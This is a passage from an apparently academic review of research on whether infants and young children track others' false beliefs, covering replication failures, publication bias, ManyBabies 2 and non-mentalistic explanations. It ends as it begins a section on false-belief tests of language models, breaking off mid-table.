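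Each child in these studies contributed a single test trial, which is a noisy measure. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues had therefore designed a task with twelve trials, and in 2017 they reported that three- and four-year-olds looked at the place that fitted a character's false belief slightly more often than chance (54%). In *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction* (2022), Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues repeated the task with the original animations, in which a mouse runs through a Y-shaped tunnel and hides in one of two boxes at its ends, and another animal goes in after it. The original samples had 26 and 31 children. The replication followed 185, though not all took part at every age.

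The children saw six trials of the last-place version and six of the first-place version, mixed with ten familiarisation trials in which the second animal saw where the mouse hid. The score combines which side the child looked at first and which side the child looked at longer, and 50% is chance.

| Age | Familiarisation | Last-place version | First-place version | Both versions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
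| 27 months | 71% | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| 36 months | 69% | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| 52 months | 70% | 55% | 45% | 50% |

The combined score, the original measure, is at chance at every age, but the separate scores all differ significantly from chance, in opposite directions. In the first-place version, a child who looks at the believed place 42% of the time looks at the mouse's last hiding place 58% of the time. The scores for looking at the last hiding place are therefore 60% and 58% at 27 months, 57% and 57% at 36 months, and 55% and 55% at 52 months. Whether the second animal had seen the mouse change boxes made almost no difference to where the children looked.

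Several other teams, including Dörrenberg and colleagues (2018), had also obtained the expected result only in the last-place version. Kaltefleiter and colleagues point out that the first-place version may be harder because the child has to remember more events that the character missed. This could explain why children default to the last hiding place in that version. But the extra difficulty does not make success in the last-place version evidence of belief tracking, because a child who always defaults to the last hiding place would also succeed.

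### Helping and informing

Of the three methods, helping has the best record, although the replications support a weaker conclusion than Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello drew. They had found that infants helped a man open the box he was pulling at if he knew that someone had moved his toy to another box. If he did not know, the infants fetched the toy from its new box. Powell and colleagues repeated the false-belief half of this experiment with 94 infants of about 18 months. The experimenter left a stuffed tiger in one box and came back to find the lid locked. Fifty-nine of the infants (63%) went first to the box that now held the tiger, which is significantly above chance but lower than the 72% of 18-month-olds in the original study.

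It is a partial replication at best, because Powell and colleagues did not run the condition in which the experimenter had watched the transfer. The original argument depended on comparing that condition with the one in which the experimenter had missed it, since infants who just wanted the tiger would also have gone to its box. Other researchers ran both conditions. As Powell and colleagues report, Fizke and colleagues (2017) found that fewer than half the infants went to the toy when the adult knew where it was. Priewasser and colleagues found slightly more than half, but the figure was still higher when the adult was mistaken. The contrast has therefore appeared in more than one laboratory.

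Priewasser and colleagues also added a third box that was empty throughout. Suppose the adult wrongly believes that the toy is in the first box and then pulls at the third. An infant who tracks this belief should conclude that she does not want the toy, because she is not trying the box where she thinks it is. The infants fetched the toy anyway. They behaved as if an adult who had missed the transfer might look for her toy anywhere. To do this, they need to register that she does not know where the toy is, but not where she thinks it is.

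The clearest successful replication in this group of studies also concerns ignorance. In a task devised by Knudsen and Liszkowski, an experimenter leaves a toy in one of four containers and goes out, and someone else moves it. He either sees or misses the move, then comes back wanting to play. Powell and colleagues counted how often children pointed to the toy or told him where it was. The 16 two-year-olds did so an average of 2.16 times per trial when he had missed the move and 0.97 times when he had seen it. For 16 three-year-olds, the averages were 1.53 and 0.72. Both differences were significant, but the samples were as small as those in the studies whose results did not replicate. Neither age group showed a significant difference on a simpler measure, whether a child informed him at all.

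### Small samples and unpublished results

Powell and colleagues say they had not originally planned to publish their replications, whether they succeeded or failed, but only the new experiments that would follow. Many laboratories work this way, so a failed replication can go unpublished while a successful one becomes part of a paper.

A worked example shows how much this can distort a literature. Suppose that toddlers look at the predicted window 60% of the time, a real but weak tendency. A hundred laboratories each test 20 toddlers and publish only if the result is significant in the predicted direction. With 20 toddlers, that takes at least 15 correct looks. The probability of 15 or more is 0.126, so about 13 laboratories publish, and the average score in their papers is

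E(*X* | *X* ≥ 15) / 20 ≈ 15.6 / 20 = 78%.

Readers see 13 successful studies that average 78%, when the true figure is 60%. If each laboratory had tested 160 toddlers, about 70 laboratories would have published, and their results would have averaged about 62%.

If toddlers instead look at random, about two of the hundred laboratories still reach 15 by luck, and their published average is 77%. The size of a published effect from small samples is therefore almost no help in telling a weak effect from no effect. The number of published successes is more informative, but only if we also know how many attempts went unpublished.

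Kulke and Rakoczy (2018) collected 65 published and unpublished studies that used spontaneous-response tasks, including 36 with anticipatory looking. They classed each as a successful replication if it reproduced all the main effects of the original, a partial replication if it reproduced some, and a failure if it reproduced none. According to Zimmer, failures and partial replications together outnumbered successes for every method. Kulke and Rakoczy did not calculate effect sizes, so a study that narrowly missed an effect in a small sample counts the same as one that found no sign of it in a large sample. Researchers with disappointing data may also have been especially willing to send them in.

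According to Kaltefleiter and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Barone, Corradi and Gomila (2019) found that positive results came mainly from early studies with small samples, and that children's performance was related to both publication year and sample size. Looking-time studies gave better results than the other two methods. Selective publication could explain why the early, small studies were more positive, but so could other causes. Early researchers may have designed their tasks with more care than those who followed, or tested each child under better conditions than a large study allows.

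### The exchange of 2018

Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate, who had worked on the original studies, responded in the same volume of *Cognitive Development* that carried the replications. They wrote that the positive evidence came from more than 30 reports using 11 different methods, and that the failed studies had departed from the original procedures in ways that could explain the failures. A group led by Diane Poulin-Dubois, which included several researchers who had run the replications, replied in *Do infants understand false beliefs? We don't know yet*.

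If infants succeed at looking, helping and pointing tasks, a flaw in only one of these methods cannot explain all the results. This argument has force, but it assumes that the published reports are a fair sample of what laboratories found. Thirty published successes are impressive if researchers made 40 attempts, but much less so if they made several hundred. Selective publication affects all 11 methods alike, so using many methods does not correct for it.

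The complaint about procedures is fair for Powell and colleagues, who changed the design, and Schuwerk and colleagues, who got the timing wrong, but it does not apply well to the later work. Three years after the exchange, Southgate helped run the two-laboratory study with the original videos, and it also failed to replicate the result. Kaltefleiter and colleagues used the original animations and took advice from an author of the study they were repeating, although they dropped its true-belief trials to save time.

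People who make this argument must also accept a weaker claim about infants. If infants expect people to act on false beliefs only when the experimenter uses doors and not a curtain, then the ability is real but less robust across tasks and situations than reviews had described.

The two sides were closer on some points than their papers' titles suggest. Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate discussed whether the anticipatory-looking task makes children predict anything. According to Kaltefleiter and colleagues, the three also held that success is solid evidence only if children pass both the last-place and the first-place versions. By that standard, none of the anticipatory-looking replications described above provides solid evidence that children under three track false beliefs.

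### ManyBabies 2

The disagreement led to ManyBabies 2, a project of ManyBabies, an international consortium of infant researchers who agree on one experiment and run it in many laboratories. Researchers from both sides, including Baillargeon, Southgate, Poulin-Dubois and Hannes Rakoczy, worked together to design a fair test that none of them could dismiss afterwards. They made it a registered report, so reviewers accepted the design and planned analysis before the researchers collected the data. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues reported the result in a 2025 preprint, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, and Zimmer's dissertation reprints the manuscript in full.

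Before testing false beliefs, the consortium tested a more basic distinction, between someone who knows where an object is and someone who does not. Its members reasoned that if the method could not detect sensitivity to this distinction, using it to test false beliefs would be uninformative. Powell and colleagues had credited infants with making this distinction after failing to find evidence that they understood false beliefs.

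In the new animation, a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs through an opaque tunnel that forks like an upside-down Y and hides in one of two boxes at its exits. The bear follows, comes out on the mouse's side and knocks on the box. After four such trials comes the test, in which the mouse first hides in one box and then runs to the other:

- *Knowledge.* The bear leaves briefly while the mouse is sitting in the first box, returns, and watches it change boxes.
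- *Ignorance.* The bear sees the mouse enter the tunnel, then goes out through a door at the back and returns only when the mouse is in the second box. It has missed both hiding places.

The bear then enters the tunnel, and the picture freezes for four seconds. The researchers recorded which exit the viewer looked at first and how the viewer divided looking time between the two exits. A viewer who tracks what the bear has seen should look at the mouse's exit more in the knowledge condition than in the ignorance condition. The main comparison used only the first test trial, so that seeing one condition could not affect how a viewer responded to the other.

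Forty-seven laboratories took part and, after exclusions, had data from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The percentages below follow from the coefficients of the statistical models in the manuscript.

| Viewers | What the bear knows | First looks at the mouse's exit | Share of looking time at the mouse's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Where the mouse is | 62% | 58% |
| Adults | Not where the mouse is | 40% | 38% |
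| Toddlers | Where the mouse is | 57% | 56% |
| Toddlers | Not where the mouse is | 69% | 66% |

The adults did what the researchers had predicted, and even favoured the wrong exit when the bear had no way of knowing that the mouse was there. The toddlers looked at the mouse's exit in both conditions, and more so when the bear was ignorant, which is the opposite of the prediction.

The consortium reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one statistical model predicts the data than another. For the adults, the factor in favour of a difference between conditions was above 1,000 on both measures. For the toddlers, it was 21.2 for looking time, which is strong evidence by the consortium's criteria, but only 2.4 for first looks, which is weak. The evidence that the predicted effect was absent is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was reversed.

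In the last trial before the test, the toddlers still looked at the correct exit more often than chance, although less often than at the start, so they had not lost interest altogether. The researchers also checked older toddlers and those who had anticipated well in familiarisation, but neither group showed the expected pattern.

In the manuscript, the researchers offer several explanations, all of which they call speculation after the fact. More time passed between the first hiding and the test in the ignorance condition, so the toddlers may have forgotten the first hiding place. They may have followed the mouse and neglected the bear. While the mouse changed boxes, toddlers glanced between the two animals much less than adults, who did so more when the bear was watching. The toddlers may not have understood that a bear standing outside the door with its back in view could see nothing.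 They may also have been bored by the knowledge condition, which resembled the four trials before it.

The most generous suggestion is that the toddlers understood the bear's ignorance and looked at the mouse because they expected it to give the bear a hint. The authors acknowledge that nothing in the data directly supports this. If researchers accepted it without a new experiment, both the predicted result and its opposite would count as signs of mind-reading, so the test could not have counted against the hypothesis. The authors propose to test this suggestion with animals that have less reason to cooperate.

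ManyBabies 2 did not test false belief. In a false-belief version, the bear would see the mouse enter the first box but miss its move to the second. The consortium has not yet reported such an experiment. Its members had also said in advance that a negative result would not support a firm conclusion about toddlers, because they had designed the ignorance condition to match later false-belief trials rather than to be as simple as possible. They now recommend that researchers working with adults move on to true and false beliefs, and that those working with toddlers first find out what went wrong. A follow-up is under way that records toddlers' gaze and pupil responses after an event as well as before it.

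No journal version seems to have appeared. In June 2025 the manuscript was under review at *Child Development*, and in February 2026 Lancaster University's repository still listed it as an unrefereed preprint.

Some of the same researchers have since reviewed ten years of ManyBabies projects. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that some findings in infant research replicate well and others do not, and that larger samples alone cannot resolve some limitations of the methods. ManyBabies 2 is an example. It included 26 times as many toddlers as the 2007 study, enough to show that the odd pattern in their looking times was probably not due to chance, but testing more toddlers would not reveal what the pattern means.

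### What a failed replication licenses

Kampis and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop citing the 2007 finding as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs, but should not cite their failure to replicate it as evidence that two-year-olds do not.

The second conclusion follows from the scores. In the familiarisation trial, which required no thought about false beliefs, 49 of 90 children looked at the correct side. That is the expected result if eight children predicted the actor's reach and the other 82 looked at random, with 41 of them right by chance. If all eight fully understood false beliefs, they would also be right in the test, along with about half of the 41, for a total of 28 or 29 out of 49. If no child understood false beliefs, the expected total would be 24 or 25. These totals are so close that the experiment can provide very little evidence about whether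 the eight understood false beliefs.

Some failed replications are harder to blame on the method than others. The children whom Kaltefleiter and colleagues tested scored about 70% in familiarisation, so the method did detect some anticipation. A group that tracked beliefs equally well should have scored well above chance in both false-belief versions. These children did not, which counts against the claim that young children track false beliefs spontaneously and reliably in a task of this kind.

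Even so, this result does not show that the children lack a concept of belief. At 52 months, the same children correctly answered an average of 1.35 out of two direct questions about false beliefs, while their gaze in the combined false-belief trials remained at chance. Adults can show a similar gap. Kampis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Leslie (2016) in which the object remained in the scene, but in the box where the actor did not expect it. Neither young children nor adults looked in advance at where the actor would search, although the adults could surely have said where that was.

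## Explanations of infant looking that need no belief attribution

Even if every laboratory reproduced a looking pattern, researchers would still have to explain it. Critics have proposed several explanations in which infants never consider what anyone believes. Some involve only memory and attention, while others credit infants with something close to a concept of belief.

### Novelty and memory

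In *False belief in infancy*, Cecilia Heyes (2014) reviewed more than 20 experiments and argued that the infants may have looked longer at whatever was newer to them. On this account, a scene is new to infants if its colours, shapes and movements differ from what they saw earlier and still remember. They need not understand that a person is reaching for a toy.

Heyes also assumes, from memory research, that a striking event disrupts memory of whatever came just before it. Psychologists call this retroactive interference and have found it in pigeons, monkeys and people. In most false-belief experiments, something moves while the actor is away, and then she reappears. Heyes suggests that her return makes infants forget the move. In the true-belief version she is there throughout, so nothing disrupts their memory. The manipulation meant to change what infants think the actor believes may therefore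 have changed what they remember.

In the 2005 study by Onishi and Baillargeon, infants first saw the actor reach towards the green box three times. Heyes's account then gives these predictions:

| Version | What happens next | What infants remember best | Newer reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, green | The yellow box moves and the actor watches | Her reaches to green | Yellow |
| True belief, yellow | The toy moves to yellow and she watches | The movement to yellow | Green |
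| False belief, green | The toy moves to yellow while she is away | Her reaches to green, because her return disrupts memory of the toy's move | Yellow |
| False belief, yellow | The toy moves to yellow while she watches, then back to green while she is away | The movement to yellow, because her return disrupts memory of the move back | Green |

The infants looked longer at the newer reach in all four versions, but the account needs extra assumptions to predict this. In the two yellow versions, a single movement of the toy has to make a reach to yellow more familiar than a reach to green, which the infants had seen three times. Recent events must therefore count for much more than earlier ones. In the last version, the actor's return also has to cancel the effect of the toy's second move but not its first.

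Heyes explains the two-window study of 2007 in a similar way. The ringing phone and the actor's turning head may have distracted the children from what then happened to the ball. If so, they looked at the window above the box where they last remembered the ball, which was the correct window in both videos.

Some experiments require infants to remember what is inside a closed box. In one by Song and Baillargeon (2008), an actor repeatedly reached for a doll with blue hair and ignored a toy skunk. An experimenter then hid each toy in its own box. A tuft of blue hair decorated the skunk's box, while the doll's was plain. When the actor had not seen this, 14-month-olds looked longer if she reached for the plain box, as though they expected the tuft to mislead her. Heyes suggests that the actor's return made the infants forget what was in the boxes, so they noticed only that she was no longer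 reaching towards blue hair. Infants who had seen the actor watch the hiding looked longer when she reached for the box with the skunk, on this account because they remembered what was inside.

In *How fresh a look?*, Scott and Baillargeon (2014) reply that they know of no evidence that infants forget repeated events so quickly, or that a returning actor disrupts their memory in this way. They also cite research on goals, in which infants who see an actor repeatedly choose one of two toys expect her to choose it again. Infants do not expect this if the second toy was visible to them but hidden from her, or if a different person reaches in the test. If infants saw only shapes and movements, what the actor could see should not affect their expectations.

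Scott and Baillargeon's most direct evidence against Heyes's account is a control for their own penguin experiment. In the original, an actor hid a key in a penguin that came apart. The 18-month-olds looked longer when she later reached for a transparent cover with a whole penguin under it than when she reached for the other cover. In the control, she made the same movements without a key, and the infants looked about equally at both reaches. The actor left and returned in both experiments, so Heyes's account predicts the same result with or without the key. Heyes replies that without the key, the infants could not tell the penguins apart during familiarisation. Scott and Baillargeon find this unlikely because one of the penguins was in pieces.

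A 2024 meta-analysis by Shari Liu and colleagues, which OneNeuro's *Babies’ long looks* (2024) summarises, tested the novelty explanation more broadly. It pooled about 20 years of experiments that compared unexpected events, such as a ball floating in mid-air, with expected ones. The experiments also measured how long infants looked at events that were visually new but ordinary. Age best predicted how long infants looked at unexpected events, while how quickly they had become bored earlier in the experiment best predicted how long they looked at visually new ones. If infants looked at unexpected events only because they were visually new, the same factors should have predicted both.

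This result counts against the idea that looking-time research as a whole measures only visual novelty. It is weaker evidence against Heyes, whose account also depends on what infants remember and imagine, since memory also improves with age. The result is pooled across physical and social events, so it can't show what infants responded to in any particular false-belief experiment.

### Rules about what people do

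Josef Perner, who helped devise the Maxi task, and Ted Ruffman suggested two other explanations in a critique published in the same issue of *Science* as the 2005 study. In the first, infants associate the actor, the toy and a place when they see all three together. A new combination takes longer to process, so infants look at it longer. In each of the four versions, the infants last saw the actor and the toy together in the place where she believes the toy to be. This explanation therefore fits all four results and does not require infants to forget anything.

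The second explanation is the behaviour rule that people search for an object where they last saw it. This rule also predicts the actor's choice in both 2007 videos, though it fits the penguin case less well. Buttelmann (2014), who ran the helping study, acknowledged that critics apply the association argument to many infant tasks.

Infants might also recognize that the actor is ignorant without attributing a belief to the actor. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018), in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, apply this idea to the helping task. In several repetitions of that task, infants responded differently in the two conditions but did not reliably choose the predicted box within each. The two-window study was meant to rule out this explanation, but attempts to repeat it failed.

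### A minimal theory of mind

*Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?* (Apperly and Butterfill, 2009) tries to explain why children fail direct questions about beliefs until three or four, although infants seem to pass false-belief tasks at 13 or 15 months. It proposes that people have two ways of tracking what others think. One is fast and undemanding but limited, and infants share it with adults. The other develops later and is slower but more flexible, and people use it to answer questions about beliefs.

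*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes what the limited system might contain. The key idea is registration. A person registers an object at the place where they last encountered it, and then acts as if it were still there. In the 2005 study, the actor registers the toy in the green box, doesn't see it move, and reaches for the green box. An infant who tracks registrations can therefore predict what a mistaken person will do.

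Registration is more general than a behaviour rule because it applies however the person encountered the object, and the same registration can predict a reach, a glance or a warning to someone else. But it is simpler than belief, because it links a person to an object and a place and leaves out how the person thinks of the object.

This limitation leads to a testable prediction. Suppose a toy is red on one side and blue on the other. An actor sees a red toy go into the left-hand box. The toy turns round inside, and she then sees a blue toy come out and go into the right-hand box. She will think there are two toys, so she should look for the red one in the left-hand box. A child who tracks only registrations will instead expect her to search the right-hand box, because there is only one toy and that is where she last encountered it.

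Jason Low and colleagues reported in 2014 that three-year-olds' anticipatory gaze has a limit of this kind. The children's eye movements reflected a character's false belief about whether an object was present, but not a false belief about which object it was. Another team found a similar limit in the gaze of adults working out what a speaker was referring to. These are only a few studies, and the first relies on anticipatory looking, whose results have been hard to replicate.

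The penguin experiment seems to contradict the prediction, since the actor mistakes one penguin for another and 18-month-olds apparently allow for this. But researchers disagree about what the infants understood. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues report that many of them and their students did not find the original interpretation compelling. When Low and Katheryn Edwards asked adults to explain a version of the scene, even those who expected the predicted reach talked about which kind of object the actor wanted, not about her mistaking one particular object for another. An infant who thought the same way would not need to represent a false belief about identity.

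### A crane in place of a person

Heyes proposed showing infants the same movements with an object in place of the actor, which would separate novelty from any explanation that involves people. If only novelty matters, the infants' looking should not change.

In 2012, Surian and Geraci used a red triangle in place of a person, and 17-month-olds still seemed to anticipate where it would go. But as Heyes pointed out, the triangle still moved like a living thing, and the study did not compare it with a matched inanimate object. In *Infants attribute false beliefs to a toy crane* (2020), Kimberly Burnside and colleagues used a toy crane that repeatedly moved towards a box containing an object. The object then changed location while the crane was away. When the crane came back, 16-month-olds looked longer if it turned towards the object's new location. According to Poulin-Dubois and colleagues,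 Baillargeon had approved the procedure, and adults watching the scene did not attribute mental states to the crane.

Researchers have treated this pattern as evidence of false-belief understanding when the actor is a person. Burnside and colleagues conclude that infants attribute false beliefs to the crane as well. Novelty would also explain the result, because the crane had always gone to the other box before.

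A defender of early competence can argue that infants count many things as agents, including the crane, because it appeared to move by itself. Heyes anticipated this reply and warned that it could make the theory untestable. There must be some objects to which infants rarely or never attribute mental states, and researchers need to specify them before seeing the results.

By nine months, infants already treat goals and preferences as specific to a person. But in a second experiment, reported in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (2020), Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois found that infants carried an expectation based on one person's belief over to another person. Infants who understood beliefs as adults do should not have done this, because one person's mistake is not evidence of what someone else thinks. The result is unsurprising if the infants expected a certain movement,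 with little regard for who made it.

### The Smurf and the attention check

In 2010, Ágnes Kovács and colleagues reported that adults and seven-month-olds take account of a bystander's belief even when it has nothing to do with their task. Adults watched a ball roll around a table, go behind a screen and sometimes leave the scene, while a cartoon Smurf watched part of the time. At the end the screen fell, and they pressed a key if the ball was there, which was decided at random. Adults who had last seen the ball leave were quicker to press the key if the Smurf had last seen it go behind the screen. Kovács and colleagues concluded that people represent others' beliefs automatically.

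Phillips, Ong and colleagues (2015), in *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind*, repeated the adult experiment three times and reproduced every statistical result in the original analysis. But when participants thought the ball was behind the screen, they tended to respond more slowly if the agent thought so too. If the agent's belief helped them detect the ball, they should have responded faster.

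The researchers then changed what the agent could believe. In one experiment, participants pressed the key when the ball was absent, so an agent who believed it was absent should have made them faster. In another, a wall permanently blocked the agent's view, so its supposed beliefs should no longer have affected reaction times. The pattern of reaction times stayed the same in both.

The cause turned out to be the original experiment's attention check, which required participants to press another key when the Smurf left. The experiment varied what the Smurf had seen by changing when it left, so the timing of this key press also differed between conditions. Responses were slowest in the conditions where participants had pressed the key most recently. Phillips and colleagues separated the timing from the beliefs in a series of further experiments. The last column below measures how far the apparent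 effect of the agent's belief depends on what the participant believes. A value near zero means that the odd pattern is gone.

| Experiment | Does the agent's belief vary? | Does the timing of the key press vary with condition? | Interaction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three direct replications | Yes | Yes | 66 to 175 ms across the three |
| Wall blocks the agent's view | No | Yes | 109 ms (49 to 169) |
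| Flashing lightbulb, no agent | No | Yes | 86 ms (32 to 140) |
| No attention check | Yes | No key press | 22 ms (−47 to 91) |
| Check when the agent returns | Yes | No | 12 ms (−35 to 59) |
| Agent, with lightbulb timed separately | Yes | No | 5 ms (−38 to 48) and −33 ms (−67 to 2) |

The lightbulb experiments are the most informative. The pattern appeared with no agent in the scene when a bulb came on at the times the agent used to leave. It disappeared when the agent was back and the bulb's timing was unrelated to what the agent had seen. Pressing the key one second closer to the end slowed the next response by about 10 to 12 milliseconds.

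In *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task*, El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues objected that participants may ignore what the agent has seen if there is no check when it leaves. They also doubted the proposed mechanism, since one response normally slows the next for only a few hundred milliseconds and the gap here was more than three seconds. So they kept the check when the agent left and gave every event the same timing in all conditions. The original effect remained among 57 students who watched Buzz Lightyear instead of a Smurf. Those who thought the ball was absent responded 12 milliseconds faster if Buzz thought it was present (*p* = .028).

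Timing therefore cannot explain every result with this task. But El Kaddouri and colleagues did not repeat the tests with the wall or the reversed response, and their conditions still differed in how many times the participant had seen the ball leave. It had left twice when both Buzz and the participant believed it was gone, but once when only the participant believed this. People who have seen a ball leave twice may be less ready to see it again.

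Phillips and colleagues say that their findings do not undermine the infant result, since the infants pressed no keys. When the screen fell and the ball was missing, the infants looked longer if the Smurf had last seen the ball go behind the screen, even when they had seen it leave afterwards. Heyes again suggests that the Smurf's return made the infants forget that the ball had left, so they expected to see the ball.

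*Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* proposes that infants take more interest in events that an agent is watching and remember them better. An infant might then remember the ball behind the screen because the Smurf was watching when it went there. The infant would have one memory of the ball and no separate record of what the Smurf believes.

A 2025 study of infants' pupils, *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, supports this possibility at nine months. Pupils widen when people are surprised. When another agent had not seen an object move, nine-month-olds were more surprised if the object later appeared where it really was. Eighteen-month-olds showed the reverse pattern and seemed to remember the true location.

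### Children who fail the easier question

When asked directly where someone will look for an object, three-year-olds who fail the false-belief task usually pass the true-belief control, because they name the place where the object is. Yet many children who begin to pass the false-belief task at four or five then start to fail the control. They say Maxi will look for his chocolate in the cupboard, even after hearing that he watched his mother move it to the drawer.

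William Fabricius and colleagues explain this with what they call perceptual access reasoning. A child who reasons this way follows two rules: people who cannot see something do not know about it, and people who do not know get it wrong. In the false-belief story, Maxi has not seen the chocolate being moved, so the child expects him to go to the wrong place. The only wrong place is the cupboard, so the child passes. In many true-belief stories, Maxi leaves after the move and comes back. The chocolate is out of sight, so the child concludes that he does not know where it is and gives the same answer. If this is right, a child can pass the standard test at four without understanding belief. Adding a third, empty location would help to reveal this, because the child would have no reason to prefer one wrong place over the other.

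Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy instead favour the explanation that older children find the question odd. Everyone in the story and in the room knows where the chocolate is, so asking where Maxi will look seems pointless. A four-year-old who has just learned that people can be mistaken may suspect a trick and look for a less obvious answer, while a three-year-old notices nothing strange. On this view, children should do better when the experimenter makes the question less odd. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür have reported such improvements, which are hard to explain if the children lack the concept of belief.

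*Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* discusses a task in which children could move a mat to one of two boxes, depending on where they expected a character to go. More children switched between the boxes in the way belief understanding predicts than in the opposite way, but 24 of the 47 moved the mat to the box with the object whether or not the character was mistaken. Even the successful children might have relied on a simple rule that seeing is knowing. To rule this out, researchers would need a story in which what the character has seen and what the character believes lead to different predictions.

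### Why a rule can always match a belief

Researchers who study chimpanzees ran into a more general form of this problem. No one can see a belief, so an animal or infant that attributes one has to work it out from something observable, such as where a person was looking. Write *o* for what the observer sees, *b* for the belief the observer attributes and *a* for the action the observer predicts. Then

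*b* = *f*(*o*) and *a* = *g*(*b*), so *a* = *g*(*f*(*o*)) = *h*(*o*).

The function *h* maps what the observer sees directly to the predicted action, and it makes exactly the same predictions as *f* and *g* together. Adding a new control to the experiment changes *o*, but the critic can extend *h* to cover it. The argument applies equally to a language model, which could in principle go directly from the words about what Sally saw to the word "basket".

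The usual reply to rule-based explanations is that belief attribution is simpler. Suppose an infant knows five signs that someone has missed an event and can predict four different things that a mistaken person might do. Direct rules would have to link every sign to every action, which takes 5 × 4 = 20 links. An infant who links the signs to a belief, and the belief to the actions, needs only 5 + 4 = 9. Onishi and Baillargeon made a similar argument in 2005, saying that infants would otherwise need a long list of rules.

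Attributing beliefs to others is a simpler explanation in this way only if infants can use all those signs and actions, and most experiments test one combination. Heyes also points out that there are several kinds of simplicity. A theory that infants attribute beliefs may be easier for researchers to use, while one based on general learning explains the behavior of infants and other animals more uniformly. Nobody has shown how to weigh these advantages.

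### The blindfold experiment

A better solution is to find a situation for which the infant cannot have learned a rule. Heyes proposed one for chimpanzees in 1998. The chimpanzee first wears two different visors and discovers that one blocks its view and the other does not. It then watches someone else wear them. It has never seen how others behave in either visor, so if it expects the wearer to act differently in each, it must be drawing on its own experience of seeing and not seeing.

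Atsushi Senju and colleagues, including Southgate and Csibra, used this idea with 18-month-olds in 2011. They held a black blindfold between each infant's eyes and various toys. Half the infants had an opaque blindfold, and the other half had one that looked identical but that they could see through. The infants then watched a video based on the two-window study. A puppet put a toy in the left-hand box, the actor put on the same kind of blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. The actor then removed the blindfold, the windows lit up, and an eye tracker recorded where the infants looked first.

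All the infants watched the same video, so its content cannot explain a difference between the groups. Of the 18 infants who had learned that the blindfold was opaque, 14 looked first at the left-hand window, where the actor should have expected to find the toy, compared with only 6 of the 18 who had seen through it (*p* = .018). The researchers did not expect a clear preference in the second group, because an actor who could see the toy leave would have no reason to choose either box.

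Heyes called the experiment very promising but thought that other explanations remained. Infants who had learned that the blindfold was opaque may have found it more interesting or unpleasant, and missed the toy's removal because they were watching the blindfold. They would then themselves have expected the toy to be on the left. The infants may also have seen people behind thick and thin cloth at home. Heyes recommended using visors that differ only in an arbitrary colour and that infants wear themselves but never see on anyone else before the test.

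Even without these problems, the design would not show that infants attribute beliefs. An infant who works out that the actor cannot see could predict where she will go by using the rule that people search where they last saw the object. Senju and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether infants also attributed a belief. The experiment is therefore better evidence that infants understand what others can see than that they understand what others believe.

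Later work has weakened confidence in the measure. The blindfold study used the same light, chime and pair of windows as the 2007 experiment, and *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* found no reliable anticipation with that set-up. Random looking would produce a difference between the groups only by chance, but with 18 children per group this can sometimes happen. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a similar effect in great apes. Apes that had experienced a barrier as opaque expected a person behind it to search in the wrong place, while apes that had seen through an identical-looking barrier did not. This supports the method, but the same question about seeing and believing applies to apes.

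### Explanations after the fact

Defenders of early competence complain that sceptics invent a new explanation after each result, such as a habit of reaching, a distraction or a rule about where people look. They argue that a critic who is free to do this can explain any result. Scott and Baillargeon add that science is cumulative, and that researchers should not have to rule out the same simple explanations in every new experiment.

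Heyes agrees that a separate explanation for each experiment is unhelpful, and so tried to explain them all with one idea in the 2014 review. But that idea needs different assumptions for different experiments. It assumes that the actor's return disrupts infants' memory in one study, that a ringing phone does so in another, and that tall screens in the caterpillar study hide the food from the infants as well as from the caterpillar. Heyes argues that the belief account also needs extra assumptions, such as that infants know an absent person cannot see, and concludes that neither account has the advantage.

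Defenders also cite the number of published studies that fit their account, but these studies are not all independent. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues found that Baillargeon and her former students had conducted 11 of the 15 published looking-time studies. Rakoczy (2012), in *Do infants have a theory of mind?*, complained that the two sides do not always mean the same thing by theory of mind. Some accept any ability that keeps an infant's expectations in line with what other people think, while others require a concept of belief.

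Researchers can make progress by testing the extra assumptions separately. Heyes's account assumes that infants forget where an object went if the actor didn't see it move. The pupil study fits this assumption at nine months, but the 18-month-olds seem to have remembered the true location, and many of the experiments that Heyes explains by forgetting involve children of about that age or older. The result is too weak to settle the matter, because the older infants' surprise showed up for less than a second and disappeared in the average over the whole five seconds. They also showed no such surprise in the true-belief trials, where Heyes's account predicts better memory.

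## False-belief stories given to language models, and what altered stories showed

A language model is easier to test than an infant in one respect, because an experimenter can change a single detail of a story and present it again in a new session, where the model has no memory of the earlier version. If a critic suspects that a model is following a rule, such as naming the object's original location, researchers can write a story in which that rule gives the wrong answer. Most of the dispute since 2023 has been about stories of this kind. Developers have long since replaced the models tested in 2023 and 2024, so the scores from those years are now useful mainly for what they show about the tests.

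### Forty tasks with controls

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported that a 2020 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved about 40% of false-belief tasks and a January 2022 version solved 70%. Kosinski compared these scores with those of children aged three and a half and six, respectively, and suggested that the ability had arisen as a by-product of training on language, which often describes what characters want, know and wrongly believe.

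The first set of stories had no true-belief controls. Kosinski added them after reviewers commented, and the revised study appeared as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). It has 40 tasks, each made up of eight short stories. In one task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves it to a box, and John comes home wanting to play with it. Four of the eight stories run as follows:

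| Version | Where the cat ends up | Where John will look |
|---|---|---|
| John is away when Mark moves the cat | Box | Basket |
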